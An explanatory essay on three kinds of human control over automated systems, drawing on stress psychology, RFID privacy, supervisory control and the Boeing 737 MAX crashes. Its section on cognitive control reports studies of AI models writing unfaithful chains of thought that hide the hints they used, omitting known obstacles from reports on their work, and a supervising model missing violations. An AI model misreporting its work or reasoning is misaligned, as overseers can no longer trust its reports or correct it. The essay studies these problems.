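# Human control over automated systems: cognitive, decisional and behavioural control

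## The three kinds of control and where the distinction comes from

An automated system is a machine or program that gathers information, decides or acts without a person performing each step. Examples include autopilots, thermostats and fridges that reorder milk. People who operate or live with such systems generally want control over them, but there are three kinds of control, and a person can have one without another. *Cognitive control* means having enough information about a system to understand what it is doing and will do. *Decisional control* means having a real choice among courses of action, including refusal. *Behavioural control* means being able to act on the system and getting feedback that shows the effect.

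The fridge's owner has cognitive control if a message in the afternoon tells her that two litres of milk will be on tonight's order. She has decisional control if she can leave the ordering function off and still have a working fridge. She has behavioural control if she can cancel tonight's order and see that the shop has dropped it. A manufacturer could easily supply only the message, in which case she would know that unwanted milk was coming but be unable to stop it.

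The three terms come from research on stress in the early 1970s. They came into use in the design of automated environments more than thirty years later, with somewhat different meanings.

### Averill's scheme for research on stress

James Averill, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, published the distinction in 1973 in a review article on personal control over aversive stimuli (unpleasant events such as electric shocks). He wanted to know whether control over such events makes them less stressful. Everyday experience suggests that it does. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a one-page look back at the article, Averill (1983) gave the example of a nervous passenger who becomes carefree, even reckless, when driving. But he saw that the concept of control was very vague, and that having control sometimes made people more stressed.

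To make the concept less vague, he divided it into three kinds of control. Behavioural control is direct action on the environment. Cognitive control means interpreting events by reducing uncertainty about them and giving them meaning. Decisional control is a choice among alternative courses of action. An experiment he had published with a colleague the year before shows why he needed these distinctions. People waiting for something unpleasant could listen for a warning signal or ignore it, and the experimenters also examined whether a response was available that would avoid the event. Listening for the signal involves cognitive control and avoiding the event involves behavioural control, but stress reactions were not simply related to either.

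The review found that each kind of control sometimes lowered stress, sometimes raised it and sometimes made no difference. Later work by Averill and others showed that the kinds do not substitute for one another and that their effects are not additive, because one kind can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of another. One reader complained that Averill was encouraging reactionary politics by suggesting that personal control could have stressful consequences. Averill admitted to sharing the general cultural bias that control is a good thing, and thought that this bias had led psychologists to overlook contrary evidence.

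These results are about stress and may not apply to the oversight of machines. The point about substitution still seems to apply, because it hardly depends on stress. Having information about a machine, however much, does not give a person the means to switch it off. Bednar and Spiekermann (2019), in *Aware but not in Control*, interviewed twelve people in depth about the digital technologies they used, and found that they were aware of the bad effects but lacked the control to change their own behaviour. Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is, and these people lacked control over themselves as much as over any device. Still, it is a clear case of cognitive control without behavioural control.

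By 1983 more than 195 publications had cited the article. Averill's explanation was that the article gave psychologists a simple way to sort the different things they had been measuring under the name of control. But the typology does not predict how much of each kind of control a person needs, or what happens when one is missing. Decades later, *Sense of control buffers against stress* still describes the relationship between the experience of control and stress as poorly understood.

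Neuroscientists use "cognitive control" differently from Averill, to mean the self-regulation of thought. *Cognitive Control*, part of the US National Institute of Mental Health's classification, describes it as a system that adjusts other mental processes in the service of a goal when habitual responses will not do. Averill's own definition is wider than designers need, because it covers both reducing uncertainty and imposing a meaning on an event. A patient who tells herself that the sting of an injection means the medicine is working has imposed a meaning and may well feel calmer, but she has learned nothing about the needle. For control over a machine, only the reduction of uncertainty is much use.

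### From stress to radio tags

In 2007, Sarah Spiekermann, then at Humboldt University in Berlin, applied the typology to automated environments. *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing* dealt with computing built into everyday objects, particularly whether people would accept it. Spiekermann focused mainly on *perceived control*, a person's belief that they can bring about or prevent an outcome, whether or not they really can. Many psychologists consider this belief a better predictor of how well people function than the control they actually exercise. But Spiekermann argued that people's behaviour also depends on whether an event is in fact controllable, and she valued Averill's three kinds of control because they connected the psychology to the practical question of what a controllable system looks like.

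(The difference between belief and fact matters more for machines than it did for stress. Averill noted that even illusory control can relieve stress, sometimes dramatically. An illusory brake pedal does nothing for the car.)

Her worked example was RFID, or radio frequency identification: small chips on goods that transmit an identifying number when a reader queries them by radio. Retailers at the time planned to put them on individual products. A chip in a jacket can go on answering after the jacket has left the shop, and the wearer notices nothing. Spiekermann interviewed consumers about what worried them in this, combined their answers with the psychology of control, and arrived at three requirements:

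- People should know when a reader is reading their tags (cognitive control).
- They should be able to determine when reading is allowed (decisional control).
- They should be able to stop the communication between tag and reader (behavioural control).

A measure can easily meet one requirement and fail the rest. A sign at the entrance to a shopping centre can inform visitors that tag readers are operating inside, but their only choice is to stay out. A foil-lined bag blocks the signal, but its owner never learns whether anyone tried to read the tags. A consent form signed once at the till gives customers some choice, but afterwards they don't know when a tag is being read and can't interrupt the reading.

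Spiekermann then reviewed 71 papers on protecting people's privacy in RFID environments and judged that 80% of them met none of the three requirements. Most of that research was about using cryptography to secure the exchange between tag and reader against outsiders, which is a different problem from letting the owner of the jacket decide. The 80% figure deserves some caution because she had drawn up the requirements herself and was proposing a rival scheme. In her scheme, the shop locks the tags by default at the exit, and the owner has to start any later communication. Most shoppers in her tests preferred to destroy the chips.

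The requirements rest on a view of privacy as control over access to oneself, which she took from the psychologist Irwin Altman. On this view, whether observation does harm depends on who can switch it on and off. She illustrated this with the telescreen in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a device that watches people in their homes. Winston Smith cannot tell when someone is watching, and he cannot change the settings. She argued that the novel would lose much of its horror if he could.

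### Why feedback entered the definition

For Averill, behavioural control meant action. It also meant action in Spiekermann's RFID requirements, specifically stopping tags from being read. The same work treats feedback separately, as one of the most widely accepted guidelines for designing interfaces that people feel they control. A definition of behavioural control for automated systems has to combine action and feedback.

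Averill's setting had built-in feedback, because someone who presses a button to avoid a shock quickly finds out whether it worked. When someone locks the tag in a jacket, however, the jacket looks the same whether the lock took effect, failed or never received the command, so the owner has no reason to try again. People cannot correct an action whose result they cannot see, and most of what automated systems do is invisible in this way.

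Engineering research on devices that move the user's body has reached a similar definition. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (2026) treats control as the ability to change a state, with sensory feedback completing the cycle as the person perceives the change, interprets it and compares it with the goal. On this account, actions go wrong when the person acts on missing or misread sensory information. So behavioural control requires at least enough cognitive control to see what one has just done.

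### What engineers mean by control

Engineers had their own vocabulary for control long before this, and it only partly overlaps with the psychological one. In control theory, a system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to the desired state in finite time, which, as Spiekermann pointed out, has nothing to do with anyone's perceptions. In the textbook case, a linear system with *n* state variables has a state *x* that changes according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the input. It is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. This test depends only on the matrices *A* and *B*, so a thermostat can satisfy it with nobody in the house.

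The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is similarly neutral. It covers observing a system's state, moving the system into another state, and handing control from one party to another. The first two correspond fairly well to cognitive and behavioural control. But the specification deliberately leaves open whether the controller is a human or some other external agent, so a system could be highly controllable in this sense while another program did all the controlling.

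When people are involved, the standard model is *supervisory control*, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan described in 1988. Computers run the process, while a human operator monitors them and intervenes when necessary. Sensors record the state of the process, and some of their data feeds directly into automatic adjustments. Computers near the equipment combine the rest and send it to another computer, which summarises it for the operator and takes the operator's commands. Spiekermann gave the example of a distribution centre with RFID readers. If a delivery matches the order, the software files it as complete without anyone looking at it. If something is missing, the software sends a warning to an employee, who takes over.

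How much a person can intervene depends on what the designers automated. Engineers distinguish automating input (collecting and interpreting information) from automating output (deciding and acting). Spiekermann went through the 2003 to 2005 issues of a leading magazine on ubiquitous computing and found 30 applications described in enough detail to classify. Of these, 28 automated input and nine automated some output, but only two, a vineyard system and a music player for athletes, really took decisions on the user's behalf. These were research prototypes from two decades ago, so the proportions are little guide to current products. Her observation about 12 of the applications has aged better. They only gathered and displayed information, so the supervisor could see the process but had no means of changing it.

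She also noticed that about two thirds of the 30 applications observed people. In a chemical plant, only the operator might want control. When the process being supervised is another person's movements or health, that person might want control too, and a change that benefits the observer can leave the person observed worse off. Averill's typology doesn't cover this conflict because his experiments each involved only one person.

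Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* uses "controllability" in yet another sense for *networked systems*, whose behaviour depends on other connected systems, often run by other organisations. A networked system is controllable in this sense if its operator can get access to the relevant parts of its partners' systems. The paper describes a telemedicine start-up that planned to use an outside video service and store patients' records with a cloud provider. Ordinary cloud services give customers little influence over their operation, so the company had to look for an unusually open one.

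Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, turned the test into a rule that organisations should avoid using external services which they can neither control nor access. As a warning, she describes a university that experimented with sending applicants' motivation letters to an outside AI service for scoring. The project leader knew almost nothing about how the service arrived at its scores, and eventually found out that its developers had trained it on Twitter posts. The university lacked cognitive control over its own admissions process. The principle looks very demanding as a general rule, because taken literally it would exclude a large share of off-the-shelf cloud software.

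### Levels of automation, and Shneiderman's objection

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank published the most influential way of describing how work is divided between a person and a machine, a scale of ten levels. The right-hand column below shows what each level leaves to the person.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | All decisions and actions |
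| 2–4 | Offers every option (2), a few (3) or a single one (4) | The choice and the action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | A yes or no |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | A veto with a deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Information afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Information for those who ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Whatever information it gives |
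| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

In Averill's terms, users lose decisional control first as they move up the ladder, between levels 5 and 7, and then cognitive control, between levels 7 and 10. The ladder has no separate level for behavioural control after the machine has started to act. This omission matters because a level 7 system with a reliable undo button arguably leaves its user better off than a level 5 system whose approved actions can't be undone.

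Engineers have refined the scheme, notably by applying it separately to four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The six levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern, from no automation to full autonomy.

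In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to the ladder itself. He argues that a single line from human control to computer control makes designers believe that more automation must mean less human control. He proposes separate axes for human control and automation. A piano has high human control and low automation, an airbag has low human control and high automation, and mousetraps and land mines are low on both. He is interested in systems that are high on both, which the ladder rules out. His examples include surgical robots, which let a surgeon make finer incisions in places that are hard to reach.

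His account of failure also fits the two axes. In the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, an automatic flight-control function depended on a single sensor. The designers believed the function could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. The designers could have automated the function and still told pilots about it.

The objection succeeds against the idea that automation and control trade off across a whole system, but it is weaker for any single decision within the system. At a given instant, either the surgeon or the software filters out a hand tremor, and Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers have to act too quickly for a person to intervene. The surgeon gives up control over details she does not care about and gains control over what matters to her, the incision. Such designs work when someone has correctly identified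 which decisions people need to keep. Shneiderman supports the framework with examples rather than measurements. His examples show that high automation and high human control can be combined, but not how often designers can achieve this.

A design can also rank low on his axis of human control even though a person operates it. *Meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, is the demand that people have substantive, not merely formal, control over an automated system. An operator who must approve a machine's proposals every few seconds, with no time to check them and no authority to refuse, has only formal control.

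## Cognitive control: knowing what the system is doing

To approve or stop an automated system without guessing, a person has to know that it exists and is active, perceive its state, understand why it is acting as it is, and predict what it will do next. Each step depends on the ones before it, and a person can fail at any of them.

### From noticing to predicting

Aviation psychologists call most of these steps *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley defined in 1988. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of a Boeing 737 MAX crash, sets out her three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter, such as terrain, other aircraft and warning lights. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future.

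If a warning light comes on during take-off, the pilot reaches level 1 by seeing it and level 2 by working out whether the aircraft can still fly safely and whether enough runway remains to stop. A novice may see everything an experienced pilot sees but fail to work this out. Level 3, anticipating what will happen next, matters because a pilot who expects an event has time to choose a response. Amalberti and Deblon found in 1992 that experienced pilots spent a significant part of their time anticipating.

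Pilots express the same needs more bluntly. Earl Wiener observed cockpits when airlines first introduced automated flight controls, and noted the questions crews asked about them. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended his list from their own studies of pilots. "What is it doing now?" is a question about perception, and "Why did it do this?" is about comprehension. Pilots also wanted to know what it would do next and asked, "How did I get into this mode?" One pilot complained that changes can creep in unless you stare at the system.

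The first step is knowing that there is a system at all, which neither Endsley's levels nor the pilots' questions cover. Pilots know this about an autopilot they switched on themselves, but someone wearing a jacket with a radio tag in it may not, and someone typing to a customer service agent may not know whether the agent is a program. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

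### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter use the term *automation surprise* for the moment when a crew discovers that the automation has done something they did not expect, or has failed to do something they expected. They found the danger greatest when the automation acts without having just received an instruction, the crew has an incomplete mental picture of how it works, and the feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak.

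Mode confusion is a common reason people lose track of what an automated system is doing. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input, as caps lock does on a keyboard. Aircraft automation has many modes and can change mode by itself in response to a pilot's input, its internal logic or outside conditions. A pilot who misses the change then takes actions that would have been correct in the previous mode.

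Although the displays usually showed the current mode, crews mostly noticed their mistakes when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews who notice a mistake this way notice it late, sometimes too late to correct it.

More training would help, but airlines are reluctant to pay for the time it takes. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took longer to learn than the time available. Some taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on ordinary flights. This usually worked, because skilled crews found ways around clumsy automation or just didn't use parts of it. Woods and Sarter thought this skill hid design problems, which became visible only when several other things went wrong together.

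Too much information can be as harmful as too little. Woods and Sarter describe an *escalation principle*, by which people must handle more information the more trouble there is in the underlying process. An awkward interface therefore takes the most attention when the operator has the least to spare. After an accident, reviewers tend to point out that all the necessary data was available, though it may well have been scattered among a dozen other signals.

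### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised* gives the death toll as 157. In both aircraft, false readings from one sensor activated a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

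Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like the previous generation of 737, on which its certification was based, and MCAS imitated the older aircraft's feel. KNKT describes how it worked. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (wing surfaces extended for take-off and landing) retracted. It took the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, from only one of two vanes on the fuselage. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a hinged surface at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high more than five seconds after MCAS had reset, it pushed the nose down again. A faulty vane that kept giving a high reading could make this happen repeatedly.

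The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The head of KNKT said that neither the flight manual nor crew training had included information about it, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Shneiderman attributes this omission to a belief that the function could not fail. The Indonesian investigators give a somewhat different explanation. They found that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, according to the list of contributing factors published by Aviation Safety Network. One assumption, from US regulators' guidance, was that pilots would react within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes. On this account, Boeing relied on pilots to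 catch the failure of a function they had not been told about.

#### What the cockpit showed

*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* reconstructs the Lion Air flight from the pilots' side and argues that the confusion began before MCAS did anything. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker started. This motor vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. It normally runs for a moment, but this time it ran for the whole flight. Within seconds, further alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about altitude and airspeed, and that there was a pressure difference in the system that simulates forces on the column. The faulty left vane caused all of these warnings, but nothing in the cockpit identified it. The 737 gives each pilot a separate set of instruments, and the crew must work out which set is right.

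The crew never got that far. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer had trouble finding. The crew then raised the flaps, a routine step after take-off, and this armed MCAS. When the nose went down, the captain extended the flaps a little and corrected the trim. MCAS would have stayed off if the flaps had stayed out, but someone raised them again. The captain countered 21 activations with his thumb switch without mentioning them, so the first officer may not have known about them when he took over the controls. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

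KNKT also listed the pilots' performance among the contributing factors. BAAA, an air accident archive, reproduces the finding that the crew could not effectively manage the multiple alerts, the repeated activations and the radio traffic, and that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training. Still, fear reduces working memory, as Barshi and colleagues point out, and a stall warning a few feet above the ground would frighten anyone.

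#### The designer's model and the pilot's

Barshi and colleagues attribute the pilots' difficulty to a gap between the designers' model of the aircraft and the pilots' own. Designers develop an initial idea of the system into a detailed model of how it works, then choose what to show on the displays and include in the manual. Pilots form their model from this information and their training, so it can lack something that was obvious in the designers' model.

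On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. Pulling back therefore still stopped a nose-down movement caused by an autopilot fault, but not one caused by MCAS. A pilot who could not tell which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether pulling back would stop it.

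Let *s* be the full state of the aircraft and *a* the pilot's action, so that the next state is *f*(*s*, *a*). An engineer who knows *f* and *s* can always calculate the next state. The pilot sees only *g*(*s*), the part of the state that reaches the displays and controls. If two states look alike, so that *g*(*s*₁) = *g*(*s*₂), but *f*(*s*₁, *a*) and *f*(*s*₂, *a*) differ, the pilot can't predict what the aircraft will do, even though it is fully deterministic. An extra indicator helps here only if it distinguishes states in which the same action has different results. None of the many alerts the Lion Air crew received distinguished such states.

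The table sets out what the crew lacked at each step.

| Step | What the Lion Air crew had | What they would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing it exists | No mention in the manual or in training | A description of MCAS |
| Perceiving its state | Trim wheels that turn whenever the stabiliser moves, whatever the cause | An indication that MCAS was moving it |
| Understanding why | A stall warning and several disagreement alerts | The fact that the left vane was wrong and MCAS relied on it |
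| Predicting | Experience of older 737s, where pulling back stopped the movement | The fact that MCAS would return after each correction, but not with the flaps out |

#### The flight before

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, Lion Air 043 from Denpasar to Jakarta. That crew had no better information about MCAS but landed safely. KNKT reports that the captain compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain then cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

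For the length of that flight, this was a counterexample to the idea that control requires understanding. But because the captain only partly understood what had happened, his log was incomplete. He recorded the two disagreement warnings and the pressure light, but left out the stick shaker because he took it for a side effect of the airspeed problem. He also did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the switches that had cured it. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, ran a test and released the aircraft. The next crew took off without knowing that the switches had saved the previous flight.

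A further alert might have helped here. The 737 MAX was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when its two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that safety was unaffected and scheduled a correction for 2020. It argued that the message was supplementary and that its checklist gave pilots no action to take. This argument is reasonable as far as the pilots are concerned, since they would not have learned about MCAS from the message. The alert would probably have been more useful to the engineer, who was looking for a fault in the air-pressure system when the fault was in a vane.

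#### Knowing about MCAS was not enough

Information about MCAS was available by the time of the Ethiopian crash. On 7 November 2018, US regulators had ordered an addition to the flight manual on how to handle a runaway stabiliser. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew "supposedly knew about MCAS" and had refreshed their training in how to disable it.

How much the crew knew is disputed. In EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS based on false sensor data. They also criticised a lack of documentation for crews. The NTSB, the US safety board, called that criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every operator of the aircraft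 four months before the crash.

Both could be right. A crew can learn from a bulletin that a function exists and how to switch it off, but this crew still had to recognise, with alarms going and little time, that they were in the situation it described. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four nose-down activations of MCAS, during which opposing it became steadily harder and finally impossible, and by then understanding what it was doing would not have helped them much.

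### When the designers do not know either

The designers of MCAS could predict its behaviour completely, so pilots could have learned much of what they needed to know from a page in the manual and a light in the cockpit. It may be that nobody can write such a page for systems that learn their behaviour from data. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has a section titled "Intellect we don't fully understand" (Pachocki, 2026).

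Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that such opacity makes an old problem worse without changing its structure. Their example is a heating system run by a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from data. The householder can't tell when or why the radiators will come on, but people have long had the same trouble with conventional automation. This seems right about the householder's experience, but the remedy is different. With a conventional controller, she can ask the manufacturer for *f*. With a neural network, the manufacturer can give her the millions of learned numbers that exactly determine the radiators' behaviour, but she can learn almost nothing from them about why the radiators come on.

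The usual proposal is to have the system produce explanations, and the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be enabled to understand them. Schrills and Franke give the example of a program in an emergency ward that uses a patient's health data to predict what resources the patient will need. The staff know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need more resources than predicted. If the program listed what it had taken into account, they could see that language was missing and correct for it. But Schrills and Franke say only that explanations improve control "in theory", and they present their own model as a framework that still needs testing.

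### Whether explanations restore understanding

An explanation can be unreadable, incomplete or false. Many current AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a *chain of thought*, and developers use this text to check on the models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring its *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and its *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Neither measures *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects how the model arrived at the answer, so a chain of thought could score well on both and still give a plausible but false account.

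In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, reflects how it reached its answer. They gave two models exam questions with hints about the answer and, where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of such research in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

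Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have objected to how the first experiment counted unfaithful explanations. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed because they didn't mention the hint were faithful by other measures. Their objection is good if the question is whether the text has any real connection with the model's reasoning. It matters less for cognitive control, because a reader who never sees the hint mentioned does not know that the model used it. It also doesn't apply to the invented justifications.

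Explanations do not always help whoever is checking the system. Exame also reports a test in which AISI used one AI model to supervise another. In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The supervising model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when the researchers added the full chain of thought. On these cases, the extra information made the supervisor more trusting and less accurate.

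OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the supervisor did worse. The figures cover only missed violations, so the longer records might also have reduced false alarms. AISI pointed out that two models from the same family may share blind spots. Human supervisors are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it. A fluent justification might well sway them too, but no people took part in this experiment, so it can't show that. Other researchers have found the opposite, with chains of thought exposing problems that were invisible in the actions alone. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on whether it adds evidence or merely gives the supervisor a reason to stop checking.

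An AI model's report on its finished work raises a similar problem, since the user may have no other information about that work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes testing whether its models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that kept them from completing a task. The company found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Like the Lion Air captain's log, such a report can mislead the reader even if each item in it is accurate.

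AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* for the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is close to cognitive control, and it is declining in some respects. Current models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Supervisors will then have to rely more on what a system does. Airline crews mostly discovered their misunderstandings this way, when the aircraft was already doing something they had not expected.

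## Decisional control: having a real choice

Someone who knows exactly what a system is about to do may still have no say in it. A person has a real choice about an automated system only under five conditions:

- There are at least two options, and they lead to different outcomes.
- The person has enough information to tell the options apart.
- There is time to compare them before the system acts.
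- The person has the authority to pick any of them, including refusal.
- The person can bear the cost of refusing.

A cookie banner offers only one option if both of its buttons lead to the same tracking. Similarly, a clerk who is allowed to overrule a program can't afford to do so if she loses part of her bonus each time.

### What a choice is worth

Richard Neufeld, a psychologist at the University of Western Ontario, and his colleagues turned Averill's idea of decisional control into a mathematical model. They treat decisional control as a way of coping with stress by choosing the situation where something bad is least likely to happen.

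Having more options can reduce the threat a person faces. Suppose she has *n* options, each with a threat, which is the probability that something bad happens. The threats are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she sees them all and picks the lowest. The lowest threat exceeds some value *t* only if all *n* of them do, which has probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected threat of 1/(*n* + 1). That is 0.5 with one option, 0.2 with four and 0.1 with nine, so the early additions help most. If she can't tell the options apart, she picks at random, and her expected threat stays at 0.5 however many there are.

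Shanahan and Neufeld (2010), in *Coping with stress through decisional control*, study choices made at several levels. In their example, someone has to place a psychiatric patient in long-term care and wants the lowest risk of relapse. There are several facilities, each with several wards. At each level she may choose freely, or an outside body may make the assignment and tell her either beforehand or only after she has made all her decisions. The table shows the average expected risk over 283 combinations of facilities and wards, with individual ward risks spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.99.

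| Facility | Ward | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice | Her choice | 0.10 |
| Her choice | Outside body assigns it and tells her beforehand | 0.22 |
| Her choice | Outside body assigns it and tells her afterwards | 0.46 |
| Outside body assigns it | Outside body assigns it | 0.545 |

When an outside body assigns the ward, a person has the same number of facilities to choose from, and the same chance of reaching the best ward, whether or not she learns the assignment before choosing. But knowing which ward each facility would give her cuts her expected risk by about half. In a version with three levels (towns, facilities and wards), a person who chooses the town and the facility but learns the ward afterwards faces a risk of 0.42. A person who chooses only the town, but knows in advance which facility and ward each town would give her, faces a lower risk of 0.29 despite having less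 choice.

The model probably makes blind choice look somewhat worse than it is, because its decision maker always picks the facility that contains the single best ward. If one facility has wards at 0.1 and 0.9 and another has wards at 0.3 and 0.4, she picks the first, although a random ward there averages 0.5, compared with 0.35 in the second. Someone who compared averages would do better. This doesn't affect the simpler example, where the person knows nothing that could distinguish the options.

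Choosing also takes effort. With ten facilities of ten wards each, a person who knows the ward assignments has ten possible outcomes to think about. If she doesn't know them, she has 100, as many as if she could choose freely. Choosing blind therefore takes as much mental work as choosing freely, with little of the benefit. Shanahan and Neufeld consider this work itself a source of stress, which may partly explain why Averill found that control sometimes made people more stressed. In earlier experiments, Paterson and Neufeld saw more signs of stress when people chose blind, and when they had more to process under time pressure.

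The model describes an ideal decision maker. In a later thesis, Grant compared it with people's actual choices and traced some of the departures to differences in how people connect a choice with a threat. Still, the main result hardly depends on psychology. For example, a privacy menu with thirty switches gives very little control to someone who doesn't know what any of them does.

### When approval becomes a formality

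A person who supervises an automated system can often only accept or reject its output, and many supervisors gradually stop rejecting it. *Complacency* means that they stop checking the system because they assume it is working. *Automation bias* is a closely related problem in which they follow the system despite conflicting evidence. Psychologists attribute both to excessive trust.

Trust is only part of the difficulty, and even a thoroughly sceptical operator would face the problems Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that organisations often give decisions to a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, and then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. She also noted that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, and that operators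 lose skills they don't practise.

Complacency appears mainly with machines that are reliable but imperfect. Operators watch a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one, especially when they have other tasks to do. Improving a mediocre system may therefore make its remaining errors more dangerous, because operators are less likely to notice them. Experts seem about as prone to complacency as novices, and training does little to prevent it.

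In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes a program that helps caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to follow up. The caseworkers were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the program's. A caseworker who does this still officially makes the decision, but the county loses the independent opinion it employs her to give.

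It is hard to tell from approval records whether a reviewer is checking a program's proposals or approving them unread. If 99 out of 100 proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99 and a reviewer who never reads them approves all 100. To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to look at the errors separately, for example by planting some known ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

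The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them, but this ability is of little use to someone who never sees a reason to use it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that users of current AI systems seldom see such reasons. People use most tools without thinking about them until they notice a sign of a fault. For example, a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding her breath will pause the MRI scan. But an AI system's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, and the system may show high confidence in it. As a result, some users accept bad advice and others reject good advice.

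Buijsman and colleagues also collect evidence that relying on AI weakens the skills people need to disagree with it. As financial professionals relied more on decision support, they reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do their work unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. In a test of peer review, students gave more specific and relevant feedback with AI prompts, and did significantly worse once the prompts were removed. This last result shows dependence on the prompts more than loss of skill, since nobody followed the students over a long period. Much of the other evidence comes from self-reports or comparisons between groups, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

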